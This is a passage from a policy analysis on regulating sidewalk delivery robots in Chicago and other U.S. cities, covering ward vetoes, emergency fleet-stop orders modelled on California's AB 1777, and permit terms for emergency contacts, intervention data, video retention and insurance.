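The city could check the petition entries by asking the companies for the matching logs and video. Checking 1,000 entries at 15 minutes each would take one person about six weeks. This would give officials a much better basis for their 2027 decision than either the petition or the companies' assurances.

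Chicago aldermen have already made some decisions ward by ward. 1st Ward Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the companies expand there after 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with the plan. He let Coco keep its small area east of Wood Street, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentage is a poor measure of what the average resident thinks. In the 34th Ward, where Coco had started, Alderman Bill Conway told Axios he had received only a handful of questions.

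A ward veto lets residents influence what happens on their own street, but it depends on one politician's judgement rather than a published safety standard. The city would do better to publish criteria, such as a minimum sidewalk width and a maximum number of blocked-ramp complaints, and apply them everywhere.

Serve expanded to the South Side in December 2026, about six months before the pilot's end date. The council doesn't appear to have voted on the pilot's future before the expansion. Expanding a trial before deciding whether it worked makes it harder to stop, because more restaurants and customers come to rely on it.

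### Who can order a fleet to stop

To write a ticket for a robot's violation, a police officer has to identify the company, the robot, the time and the place. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends that every robot carry its own identifier and the company's name and contact details, and that police develop training and procedures for dealing with robots. State law determines whether the ticket goes to the company or to an employee.

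A single fine probably won't change much for a company with hundreds of robots. Losing permission to operate is a more serious threat. PennDOT, for example, can suspend a company that breaks the reporting rules and revoke its authorisation if its robots can't operate safely.

A robot may not understand a police officer's raised hand, so stopping it on the spot requires a remote operator to see or hear the officer and act. That operator may be in another country, where a Chicago officer has no authority. The legal duty to obey should therefore rest on the operating company. An order to Uber wouldn't be enough, because Uber can stop sending deliveries but can't halt robots already on the street.

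None of the American robot laws described here appears to let an officer on the street halt an entire fleet. Agencies that grant permits can suspend them, but suspension is better suited to repeated bad behaviour than to an emergency, such as a faulty software update that is sending robots into traffic.

California's law on driverless cars, Assembly Bill 1777, is a better model. It was enacted in 2024, and its main requirements took effect in July 2026. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and it then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. A delivery robot at 5 mph can travel 268 metres in two minutes, so a similar law for sidewalks should require a faster response.

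Such an order should require the company to move its robots off roads, tracks and curb ramps before parking them. It should also state the area it covers, how long it lasts and who can lift it.

Companies would reasonably worry about prank calls, so city dispatchers could use a registered phone line and a code to prove who they are. Once the company has verified the call, it should comply immediately and raise any objections afterward, because stopping a fleet unnecessarily usually just means some meals arrive cold, while wrongly refusing could put a robot in front of an ambulance.

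### What a permit should require

Cities that can set their own permit terms should first require a **live contact** who can stop any robot in the fleet and can be reached by phone within 30 seconds whenever robots are out. A small company already needs someone to supervise its robots, which weakens any objection to the cost. Serve says it already provides such a contact for emergency services, so it would have little to add. The city should make unannounced test calls, because a number that worked when the company applied for its permit may go unanswered a year later.

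A permit should also require intervention data, along with the number of trips, miles and road crossings. Companies can object that these figures reveal trade secrets and that each company counts interventions differently. The city can protect trade secrets by publishing only totals, and it can make the counts consistent by defining "intervention" itself.

A more serious objection is that companies might discourage remote operators from stepping in if a high intervention rate looks bad. The city therefore shouldn't cap the rate or rank companies by it. It should look for sudden changes and for crossings where robots repeatedly need help, then check a sample against the logs.

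**Video retention** is harder, because the cameras record everyone who walks past. Each Coco robot has five always-on cameras. In October 2026, two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, such as facial features, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy*. Keeping all footage for years would make the privacy problem much worse.

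Hoboken barred the robots that surveyed its sidewalks in summer 2026 from storing personal information. That rule makes sense for measuring curb ramps, but a delivery robot shouldn't delete all its data immediately, because its video may be the only evidence of what happened if it hits someone.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep all footage for two weeks, so that people have time to report a collision the robot didn't detect. The company would then save only the minutes around a reported incident until the deadline for a lawsuit passes. The permit should forbid using the saved footage for face recognition or advertising. A person like Gordon-Washington should be able to have footage preserved through 311, without filing a police report.

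A higher insurance minimum is the simplest term to enforce, because an official only has to read a certificate. Startups shouldn't be exempt, although companies can argue that a $1 million minimum would shut them out, because startups are the least able to pay for a serious injury themselves.

Chicago and Los Angeles could put all four terms into their permits. Philadelphia would need PennDOT to impose them, and the department can attach conditions to its authorisations. Those conditions should be enough for the contact, data and video terms, but raising the insurance minimum would probably require a new law.

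Someone also has to check that companies comply, and AAMVA warns that local agencies may lack the resources. Per-trip fees wouldn't pay for much in a small city. If Glendale had charged 50 cents for each of Serve's 20,000 deliveries, it would have collected $10,000 in about 18 months, far less than an inspector's salary. Glendale, Culver City, Santa Monica and West Hollywood could share one inspector and a common reporting form, which would also reduce paperwork for the companies.
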